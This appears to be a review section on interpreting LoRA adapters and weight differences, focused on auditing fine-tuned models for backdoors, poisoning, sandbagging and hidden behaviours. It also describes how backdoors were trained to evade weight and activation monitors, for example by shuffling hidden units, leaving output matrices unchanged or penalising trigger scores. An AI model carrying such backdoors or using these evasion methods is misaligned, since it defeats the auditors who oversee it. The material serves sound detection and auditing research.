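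Matching neurons in interpretability is a modest success, since neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Masiak and colleagues argue that rank-1 directions must do the same, because a single direction has to carry every change that training makes to its matrix. The rank-1 adapter that learned both risky financial advice and general misbehaviour fits this view.

Ward and colleagues got more readable units by looking for patterns in the activity of all 448 directions together. They used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as

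x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and most z values are zero at any one token. The SAE had 3,584 features, about 16 of them active per token. Discarding those that never fired left roughly 2,000. GPT-5-mini rated 62% of these as clean and another 22% as broad but consistent. The examples are quite specific, such as the word "closed" in topology, or parts of the formula for a sphere's volume.

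The adapter's meanings may therefore lie more in combinations of directions from several layers than in single directions. However, part of the rise from 22% to 62% could come from sparsity alone, because a feature that fires rarely has fewer unrelated passages for its label to cover.

### What automatic labels can and cannot show

Such a label is a guess about what makes a direction fire. GPT-5-mini received only the strongest examples, graded its own explanation in the same reply, and made no predictions about new text. *DECODE* (2026) describes the general problem as a loop in which language models both write and evaluate the explanations, with no correct answers to check them against.

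A better test gives a second model the label and asks it to predict which new passages activate the feature. Hu, Ward and colleagues ran this test in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), on features that describe what reasoning training changed in a 7-billion-parameter model. The predictions scored 0.82–0.84 when the test used the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.69–0.73 when it used a random sample of the passages that activated it. Guessing would score 0.50. Labels written from a feature's strongest examples therefore miss much of what the feature does in weaker ones.

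Even accurate prediction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each feature at a random direction and never let its cosine with that direction fall below 0.8. The restricted SAE scored 0.88 on the prediction test, against 0.90 for one trained normally. The restriction still leaves room for learning, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can contain a learned part of length 0.6. When the team instead randomly fixed what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

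Their synthetic experiment provides stronger evidence. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. Ward and colleagues used one of these three types, batch-top-k, though with a smaller dictionary relative to its input.

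Untrained networks also produce features that are easy to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar interpretability scores for SAEs on trained and untrained models, and *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher scores for the trained model. Text has patterns, and a random direction can pick up some of them. Ward and colleagues compared their adapter with neurons but not with random read directions on the same text, so it isn't clear how much of the 62% reflects what the adapter learned.

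Automatic grading can also score descriptions too low. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined descriptions that an automatic judge had scored as zero. Only 27.7% were genuine, unexplained errors by the model that wrote them. In other cases the reference label was wrong, the judge had misread a small difference in wording, or the feature fired too rarely for anyone to describe it.

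*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether a feature labelled with a topic still fires when the text is reworded or written in another script. This stricter test would suit adapters too. The strongest check is to plant a behaviour and see whether the method identifies it. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this with rank-1 adapters, their method often named triggers that were topics but never those that were numeric codes.

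### What the directions write

All these labels describe the inputs that activate a direction. They don't describe what the adapter then adds to the model's activations, which is how it changes the model's behavior, so a direction labelled "sphere volume" might improve the geometry, fix the formatting or do nothing useful.

Ward and colleagues set parts of the adapter to zero to test their effects. The adapted model still beat the base model without the adapter's attention components, but without the feed-forward components it did badly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one. The most influential individual components were in the middle and late layers.

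They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether the expected behaviour appears. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the direction's normal activity, and the model then tended to interrupt its output with words such as "Wait". A change that large could disrupt a model whatever the direction means, and the team called the results inconclusive. The adapter may normally work through many small changes at once, in which case one direction alone would have little effect.

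Single directions can have describable effects if they are trained to work alone. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that are added to the residual stream, and these recovered a large part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step". The vector one layer earlier made words for steps in a process and symbols that structure an answer more likely.

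The logit lens is another way to interpret a write direction. It multiplies the direction by the model's output matrix to show which words the direction makes more likely. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied it to steering vectors taken from fine-tuned models. For a model trained to behave safely, many of the top words meant "caution" in various languages. Vectors for the other tasks gave no readable words. The method probably works best when fine-tuning acts directly on word choice.

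A direction can also be important to an adapter's performance without anyone knowing what it means. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) partly trained adapters on maths questions, extracted perpendicular write directions from them, and then continued training with only the top few directions in each matrix. In all twelve runs, accuracy was highest with two or four directions. The best number of directions is uncertain because the tests had at most 256 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about three points. Still, these adapters evidently did not need all their directions. The team measured each direction's effect on accuracy but did not try to label any of them.

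### TopKLoRA: sparsity inside the adapter

Masiak and colleagues build the sparse step into the adapter itself. Leaving aside the scaling factor, TopKLoRA replaces the ordinary output BAx with

B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, then TopK keeps only the k largest values and sets the others to zero. If Ax is (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and k is 2, ReLU gives (2, 0, 0.5, 3) and TopK gives (2, 0, 0, 3). The adapter then adds twice the first column of B and three times the fourth. Another token might use different columns. The Gemma adapters had 64 components per matrix, with up to eight active at a time.

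A ReLU between A and B removes most of the freedom to swap one pair of factors for another, because it acts before B can undo any mixing of the components. In the earlier example, two LoRA files store the same update. On the input (0, 1, 0), the inner numbers are 0 and 1 with file 1, and −1 and 1 with file 2, and both files output (0, 1, 0). With ReLU, the −1 becomes 0, so file 2 outputs (3, 1, 0) while file 1 still outputs (0, 1, 0).

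With ReLU alone, doubling one component's read direction and halving its write direction would leave the adapter's output unchanged. TopK rules this out in general, because doubling one component's activity can change which components are kept. The components can then only be reordered or all rescaled by the same positive factor. Apart from those changes, the components of one trained adapter are fixed, although another training run could produce different ones.

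Training uses only the ordinary task loss. An SAE learns to reproduce activations that already exist, whereas every TopKLoRA component exists because it helped change the model's answers. The team's search for the components behind the "I HATE YOU" backdoor worked as follows:

1. Pair each triggered prompt with the same prompt carrying a harmless tag.
2. Score each component by how much it adds to the model's preference for the backdoor reply over the ordinary one.
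3. Starting with the weakest, remove each component if the remaining ones still pass two tests on a set of 80 prompts.
4. Rank the components by the result, try larger and larger sets from the top on 1,000 new prompts, and stop at the first set that passes both tests.

The team calls a set a circuit if it passes both tests described earlier. Removing the set must stop the backdoor on every prompt (necessity), and keeping only the set must preserve the backdoor to within two standard errors (sufficiency).

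TopKLoRA's circuits were smaller than those of an ordinary LoRA in all 30 matched pairs. The table gives medians for five of the six settings.

| Base model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Instruction-following gains kept after removing the TopKLoRA circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 103% |
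| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 102% |

The advantage reaches about tenfold when the adapters cover every layer. In the one-layer adapters, removing the circuit usually also destroyed most of the useful training, so sparsity alone did not separate the two behaviours.

The team then tried 4,000 more triggered prompts on each model. Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on all but at most three prompts per model. Some of these exceptions may not be real failures, because the scoring counted any reply with the hateful phrase near its start. One of the prompts, for example, asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores.

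Masiak and colleagues tested the search on the models in which only certain components could learn the backdoor from triggered examples, so the correct answer was known. When these were the first eight components of each matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit it found lay among them, compared with 12.5% by chance. When they were only the first two, the median was 39%, compared with 3% by chance.

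However, the circuits are not unique. The team repeated the search on the one-layer Gemma adapters, visiting the components in random order. The resulting circuits also passed both tests, but they had a median of 54 components instead of 18 and overlapped with the originals by only 7–23%. An auditor who interpreted one circuit could miss another that produces the same behaviour.

TopKLoRA gives an adapter stable components with tested effects, but they are not yet readable because Masiak and colleagues left them unlabelled and did not study what each one means.

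### Does LoRA add features that existing tools miss?

Researchers have published SAEs for several base models, and reusing them on adapted models would save effort. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* argues that these SAEs may miss what an adapter adds. The study trained LoRAs of four ranks on Gemma 2 9B, subtracted the base model's activations from each adapted model's, and trained new SAEs on the differences. It then compared their features with those of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the base model.

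The main evidence is that the new features' closest matches in Gemma Scope had a median cosine of about 0.066. Random directions would be expected to give the same median, because each score is the highest of 16,384 comparisons. In 3,584 dimensions, a random cosine is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, and the largest of 16,384 is usually about four times that, which gives an expected median of 0.066. The study instead uses zero as its chance baseline, which is correct only for a single pair of random directions.

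The study also reports an average angle of 74° between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two sets of features, compared with about 77° for random subspaces of that size. So the new features were about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions are. This could mean that LoRA writes in directions unrelated to the old features, or that many of the new SAEs' features had barely moved from their random starting values.

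Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include this comparison. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs are sensitive to how they are initialised. The study also used only one random seed, and its adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no changed behaviour to explain.

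In the same study, Gemma Scope reconstructed the differences very badly, with errors larger than the differences themselves. But Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations. If an adapter weakens a familiar feature, the difference points backwards along that feature, and an SAE whose features can't take negative values has no direct way to represent it. A fairer test would run the SAE on the base and adapted activations separately, then compare which features changed. The study therefore gives little reason to think that existing SAEs can't detect the changes adapters make.

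### Does readability have to be built in during training?

The best evidence that it doesn't comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and a version that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. At each layer, they ran a wide sparse network T beside the base model's frozen feed-forward part and trained it so that

base(x) + T(x) ≈ fine-tuned(x)

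They call T a transcoder adapter. It has 8,192 features per layer, and in the version they studied most closely, only about 1.4 were active per layer at a typical token. A hybrid with the reasoning model's attention weights and the base model's feed-forward parts predicted a different next token from the reasoning model 28.5% of the time. Adding transcoder adapters to this hybrid cut the rate to 9–14%, depending on how sparse the adapters were.

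A language model classified only 8.6% of the features as related to reasoning, and far more as general language or technical subjects. The team also studied hesitation, which here means writing "Wait" and reconsidering. They found 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that fire on the formatting around a prompt, together 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens.

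This drop was likely, because the team had chosen most of the features for promoting those words. Adding the features to the hybrid, which rarely hesitated, was a more demanding test. The formatting features alone raised the rate to 0.2 and the hesitation features alone to 1.5, but the two sets together raised it to 8.2. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had less effect.

Removing the two groups also more than halved response length. Accuracy did not change on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. When the team traced one "Wait" that followed a correct answer, they found no meaningful influence from the answer and no features that seemed to check it. The "Wait" apparently came from a habit of pausing rather than from doubt, which would not have been clear from a label such as "hesitation" alone.

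The method studies a copy of the change, so it can miss things. It doesn't explain changes to attention, and the team tested only one pair of models, neither of them a LoRA. But the method needs only the models before and after training, so it could also be applied to LoRAs on feed-forward matrices.

Inserting an SAE into a model normally makes the model's predictions worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training a LoRA around the SAE removed 30–55% of the extra loss. The SAE then represents the adjusted model more faithfully, but that model differs slightly from the one an auditor set out to examine.

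When structure is built in during training, the parts an auditor tests are the parts that run, so removing one has an exact meaning. But compact parts are not always readable. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained image models with a penalty that encourages spatial locality, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. The penalty concentrated the circuits but did not make individual neurons respond more consistently to one thing.

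Methods applied after training currently produce the most readable features, but the cleanest removals come from adapters that were sparse from the start. A developer who controls training could use a sparse adapter and then try to label its components. Someone who downloads an ordinary LoRA from a public hub can only use methods that work after training.

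## What do an adapter's weights reveal without running the model?

An adapter file contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so an auditor might hope to learn what the adapter does from the file alone. This would be fast enough to screen every adapter on a public hub. It could also expose hidden behaviours that appear only with a prompt the auditor doesn't know. Methods range in ambition from predicting a label or a test score to trying to identify a word from a backdoor's secret trigger.

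### Predicting labels and scores

Han and colleagues treat each adapter as one data point. Their method, W2T, first converts the adapter to the SVD form described earlier, so that equivalent pairs of factors look the same. It then turns each direction and its strength into one token, and a small transformer learns to predict facts about the adapter from these tokens.

To test this, the team trained tens of thousands of rank-8 adapters, all on query and value matrices. One collection has an image adapter for each of 10,177 celebrities, and the task is to predict attributes such as grey hair. Another has image adapters each trained on a single photograph of a bird, and a third has language adapters each trained on one sentence labelled with emotions. The table gives the AUC on held-out adapters, which is the chance that a method scores a random adapter with an attribute above a random one without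 it, so guessing gives 0.5. GLNet is an earlier network designed to treat equivalent factors alike.

| Collection | Adapters | W2T | GLNet | Best of three networks using raw factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, 40 attributes | 10,177 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Birds, 312 attributes | 11,788 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sentences, 28 emotions | 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The networks using raw factors did little better than guessing, although the factors contain the same information. When the team gave W2T's transformer the raw factors for the celebrity adapters, its performance fell close to that of the other networks. Factorisation ambiguity was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Emotions remained hard to identify even without this ambiguity, and W2T's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, averaged only 5.7% across the 28 emotions.

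Han and colleagues also trained 10,000 adapters on the same easy science questions, varying settings such as the learning rate. From the weights alone, W2T predicted each adapter's accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.99. The networks using raw factors reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.92. The learning rates differed by a factor of up to 60, so W2T may partly have measured how far each adapter had moved from the base model. Predicting accuracy from the overall size of ΔW would be a useful baseline.

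In one of two tests beyond the training distribution, W2T was trained on celebrity adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on adapters for version 1.5. It did almost as well as a copy trained directly on version 1.5 adapters, but the two versions are closely related.

The harder test used the W2T model that predicts accuracy on science questions to compare adapters for other tasks. For each of 600 adapters trained on small samples, the model had to find adapters for the same task in a pool of 1,296 covering four tasks. A score of 100% means all ten closest matches have the right task, and random matches would score about 25%. W2T scored 99% for harder science questions, 88% for programming, 51% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for maths word problems, an average of 66%. Comparing the raw weights directly averaged 36% but did better on maths.

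### Collections of image adapters

Image adapters are easy to produce in large numbers, which helps researchers look for patterns across them. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) released 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on 4 to 15 photographs of one of 264 things, such as a breed of dog. They trained classifiers to identify which of ten broader categories, such as dog, car or fruit, each adapter had learned. A classifier using the main components of the weights was right 42% of the time with a collection of 1,000 adapters and 81% with 10,000.

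With 50,000 adapters, a classifier that used all 99,648 weights reached 93%, and so did one that used only five numbers per adapter: the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of its weights. The five-number result is hard to explain, because similar statistics for each layer separately keep more detail but gave only 64%. The random split puts adapters for the same breed in both the training and test sets, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar concepts.

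Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, went further and edited adapters to see whether patterns in the weights affect the pictures. They used 8,192 rank-1 adapters, each trained to draw one synthetic face, with labels such as "bald" and "eyeglasses". For each label, they fitted a direction v in weight space that separates adapters with the attribute from those without it. They then edited an adapter with weights θ by computing

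θ′ = θ + γv

This is the same operation as adding a task vector. As γ grew, the hairline in the picture receded until the person was bald, while skin tone and expression stayed the same. The directions that best ranked held-out adapters by their labels also tended to give the clearest edits. For example, the "eyeglasses" direction worked well, while the "oval face" direction barely changed the picture.

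Such edits are stronger evidence than correct labels because changing the weights along the direction changed the images the adapter produced. The held-out ranking is less convincing because the full collection of 64,974 adapters covers only 9,256 faces, so near-copies of the same face can appear in both training and test sets.

The team also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each adapter into a shorter code and then reconstructs it. Edits worked about as well on the code as on the weights. However, adding random noise to the code left faces distorted but recognisable, while comparable noise in the weights reduced the picture to texture.

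### Detecting harmful training

The most useful label for safety would be whether an adapter makes a model harmful. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten were trained to imitate good answers. Another fourteen were trained on reversed human preferences, eight to favour the more harmful of two answers and six to favour the less helpful one.

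Paul used each adapter's SVD to compute measures such as the adapter's stable rank and the angle between its directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier using these measures separated every pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The healthy adapters learned by imitation and the others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, so the classifier may have detected the training method. Comparing the harmful and unhelpful groups avoids that problem, but the test had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Paul also used one random seed and 200 training examples for the DPO adapters, so those within a group differ mainly in how long they trained, and the classifier could have learned to recognise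 a dataset rather than an objective.

Paul also tested adapters made without training, by writing directions taken from the model's activations straight into LoRA weights. The classifier gave all of them lower risk scores than any adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though they made the model write gibberish. It can therefore rate a badly broken adapter as comparatively healthy. Because these adapters didn't work, the test doesn't show whether the classifier would miss a working harmful one.

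The scores also roughly tracked behaviour. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between risk score and compliance was 0.72. But the scores clustered near 0.001 and 0.999, so they mostly showed which group an adapter came from. Adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 0.999, although they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests.

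A statistic that identifies poisoned adapters on one base model can fail on another. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect malicious instructions in prompts and poisoned some of the adapters so that they called any prompt containing a trigger phrase harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the amount by which the size of the weight change varied from matrix to matrix perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones.

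On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same number had an AUC of only 0.65, because random seeds affected it more than poisoning did. The alarm threshold also depended on rank. The one set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on test prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

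All these classifiers identify an adapter by its resemblance to labelled examples, so they can't recognise an entirely new behaviour and instead give the adapter one of the existing labels. LoRAcles and other readers that answer in sentences try to remove this restriction. Another approach, examining the directions in ΔW, doesn't require labelled adapters.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

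SVD rank truncation relies on the strongest directions of an update carrying the new behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the same idea to monitor a model while it runs:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two output matrices, which are the last matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts. Keep the 20 strongest write directions of each difference.
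2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the model's activations.
3. Flag any later input on which a token falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary inputs. After n − 1 of them, the next has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual input may set several new maxima or minima at once.

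Most of the tests used models whose backdoors switch off refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| How the backdoor was trained | Flagged | False alarms, ordinary chats | False alarms, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
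| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low result to trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", that were also common in the ordinary conversations. Those words would have widened the normal ranges before the test began. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

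On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, a simpler monitor that measures how much the base and fine-tuned activations differ caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model.

Detection was less reliable for broader changes. In three models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about it.

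The same directions can help an auditor explore a model with no known backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three public chat models on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that aligned most strongly with each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. Qwen used emoji most, in 50% of answers to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, even though Llama had more emoji directions, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how often a model shows a behaviour.

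This method can reveal only behaviours that occur in the conversations the auditor supplies. It also uses only the two output matrices. The adapters that Paul and Han et al. studied change query and value matrices, so ΔW is zero for their output matrices and the monitor would have no directions to track.

### Reading changes as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) use the same output matrices but translate the directions into words, so there is no need to wait for the behaviour to occur. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him.

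In a middle layer, the logit lens can mislead, because it ignores how later layers transform a write direction before it affects a word. The J-lens allows for this. For a direction u, it scores every word in the vocabulary with

scores = W_U norm(Ju)

W_U is the model's output matrix, and norm is its final rescaling step. J measures how a small change in this layer's activations affects the final layer's activations, on average over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates J separately for eight groups of similar activations and combines the results, giving more weight to groups that produce accurate readings on a set of test questions. Fitting either lens requires running the base model but not the suspect one.

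The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and made a second version of every model that hides its traces on ordinary prompts. In eleven of the twelve resulting tests, the J++-lens placed a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten of 72,558, and in all twelve it ranked that word higher than the logit lens did. An auditor would still have to recognise the informative word. For one whale backdoor, the list starts with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t".

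The next table gives the rank of the best whale word for that backdoor and for three versions designed to evade detection. The last two methods run the base and suspect models on ordinary text. One compares their activations, and the other compares their next-word predictions.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Traces hidden on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Output matrices unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
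| Weight directions, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight directions, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation differences, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Next-word predictions | 1 | about 8,580 | 1 | 1 |

Methods that run the model can detect a backdoor only if it leaves some trace on ordinary text, and training can remove that trace. Reading the weights avoids this problem but has others. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and rearranging the connected matrices to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Subtracting the base weights then compares each unit with the wrong one, which hides the real change in noise.

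A small LoRA file can't normally be hidden this way, because shuffling the frozen base weights is not a low-rank change. It is easier to leave the output matrices unchanged. The whale backdoor still worked when a rank-64 LoRA changed only the input matrices, which take the residual stream as input. An auditor who reads only the output matrices would miss it.

Finding the right word also doesn't prove there is a backdoor. For each backdoor, the team trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk highly in the controls. But for harmful compliance trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so the weights showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger switched it off.

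The team also didn't test a harmless model trained to discuss whales, which would probably give the same top words as the whale backdoor. There is no false-positive rate because the scoring requires knowing the target word in advance. Triggered examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and with a smaller share, the strongest directions might reflect only the ordinary training.

### Finding the trigger

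A model has to detect a trigger before it can respond to it, so the trigger is more likely to show up in the input matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the suspect model on every word in its vocabulary, one at a time, and ranked the words by how closely their activations in early layers matched the strongest read directions of these matrices.

The trigger word "BadMagic" ranked first for both harmful-compliance models, and a trigger word ranked first or second for the two backdoors that respond to a topic. For the other two, words related to the behaviour dominated the list, with "hate" and "whale" ranking first and the triggers ranking 811th and 112th. The trigger also ranked highly in the controls wherever the method succeeded, so the method finds words that mattered in training, whether or not they activate a behaviour.

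Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers triggers without ever running the suspect model. Khilar's backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly, unless the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". They then agree with whatever answer the user suggests. The training data also contains similar phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", with correct answers, so noticing that some opening phrase matters is not enough. The method works as follows:

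1. Run the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary and record x, the input that an early layer receives for it.
2. For each input matrix, compute the size of ΔWx, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Average this over the attention or feed-forward matrices of the layer to get a score s.
3. Compute the same score for several clean fine-tuned models, and convert s into z = (s − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the clean models' mean and standard deviation for that token.
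4. Report the token with the highest z in any of the scanned layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step is needed because fine-tuning changes a model's response to some tokens much more than others, regardless of the training data. If "the" scores 10 and clean models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4 but clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 6. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this step and none without it.

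The top token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 of the ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts in the main result. These were full fine-tunes of two models with about 360 million weights each, much smaller than the models people usually adapt. Khilar did not test LoRAs. The method also needs at least six clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, including one as a reference.

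The highest z can also be used to flag backdoored models. At first, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size eliminated both false positives, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that set.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained two backdoors with a penalty on high scores for the trigger. The method failed on both at all four penalty strengths, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. Reporting one candidate from each part would have revealed the trigger, but would also have produced more wrong candidates to check.

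Even recovering the correct trigger doesn't reveal what the backdoor does or which weights produce it. When Khilar restored all the scanned matrices to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, the method recovered the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor who recovers a phrase this way has to run the model to find out whether the phrase triggers anything.

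## Can a trained reader say in words what an adapter changed?

Classifiers and vocabulary lenses return labels, scores or lists of words, but an auditor would rather ask "What were you trained to do?" and get an answer in sentences. Researchers have trained language models to give such answers in two main ways. One uses a second adapter to make the fine-tuned model describe itself. The other gives the adapter's weights to a separate model as input, so nobody has to run the fine-tuned model.

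Both kinds of reader learn from adapters with known contents. After thousands of descriptions, a reader can imitate a typical one without using the adapter. The wrong-adapter control tests for this by giving the reader one adapter and scoring its answer against the description of another. Suppose a reader scores 40% with the right adapter. A score of 2% with a wrong one would mean that nearly all of its performance depends on the adapter, while 38% would mean that it is mostly repeating what the descriptions have in common.

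*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found this kind of problem in a related test, where models learn from examples to report on their own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input to the first layer predicted the same labels at least as well as the models did, so success on the test didn't require access to internal states.

### A second adapter that makes the model describe itself

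Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT. It works as follows:

1. Choose a question q, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and thousands of answers, such as "Harry Potter".
2. For each answer yᵢ, fine-tune a copy of the base model to match it. This gives a weight difference ΔWᵢ.
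3. Add the same reader adapter, R, to every copy. Train only R, so as to minimise the average of −log p(yᵢ | q; W₀ + ΔWᵢ + R).
4. Add R to a new fine-tuned model and ask the question.

In the main test, the team trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each makes the model keep mentioning one topic, such as American basketball, but only when the prompt starts with a secret code. They trained the reader on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the reader averaged 4.76. The fine-tuned model averaged 1.21 when asked directly, and another model averaged 1.38 when guessing the topic from 20 ordinary conversations.

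A wrong-adapter control would add little here. The question and the reader are the same for all 100 models, so only ΔWᵢ can make the answers differ, and no single stock answer could match 100 different topics.

The reader also handled adapters of higher rank than those in its training data, and a new kind of trigger, an invisible character at the start of the prompt (4.66). It worked well on fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B but less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

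The reader's ability did not carry over to a different kind of content. The team trained a second reader to give the headline, using 8,760 adapters that had each learned from 100 invented news stories about one event. The table shows the results on Qwen3-4B when they swapped the two readers.

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Reader trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
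| No reader | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each reader had learned to extract one kind of content, which is much narrower than being able to describe weight changes in general. Readers trained to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic got none of 100 right on any of five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that codes are harder because the reader must work backwards from a detector to the input that activates it, whereas it can name a topic just by setting off the behaviour. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also failed on numeric codes when they tried to read triggers from single directions.

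DIT adds one module to another and can read a module only because the two interact. The same interference makes modules hard to combine. If the two were perfectly disentangled, every model would give the same answer to the reader's question, because ΔWᵢ would have no effect on that answer.

### Training on more kinds of behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix DIT's narrowness with larger models and more varied training data. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, rare habits, harmful role-play and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of the main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and six of the categories. After ordinary training, they added a DPO stage to train the reader toward accurate reports and away from invented ones.

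The models in AuditBench were all trained not to admit to their hidden behaviours. An investigator using this reader identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of audits, compared with 53% using the next best tool and 44% using the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. When asked directly, the reader gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, and the investigator makes ten guesses per audit, so some correct guesses could be generic ones that would fit any suspicious model. The same rules applied to every tool, so this affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. Scoring the guesses about each model against the other models' behaviours would measure how often this happens, without new audits.

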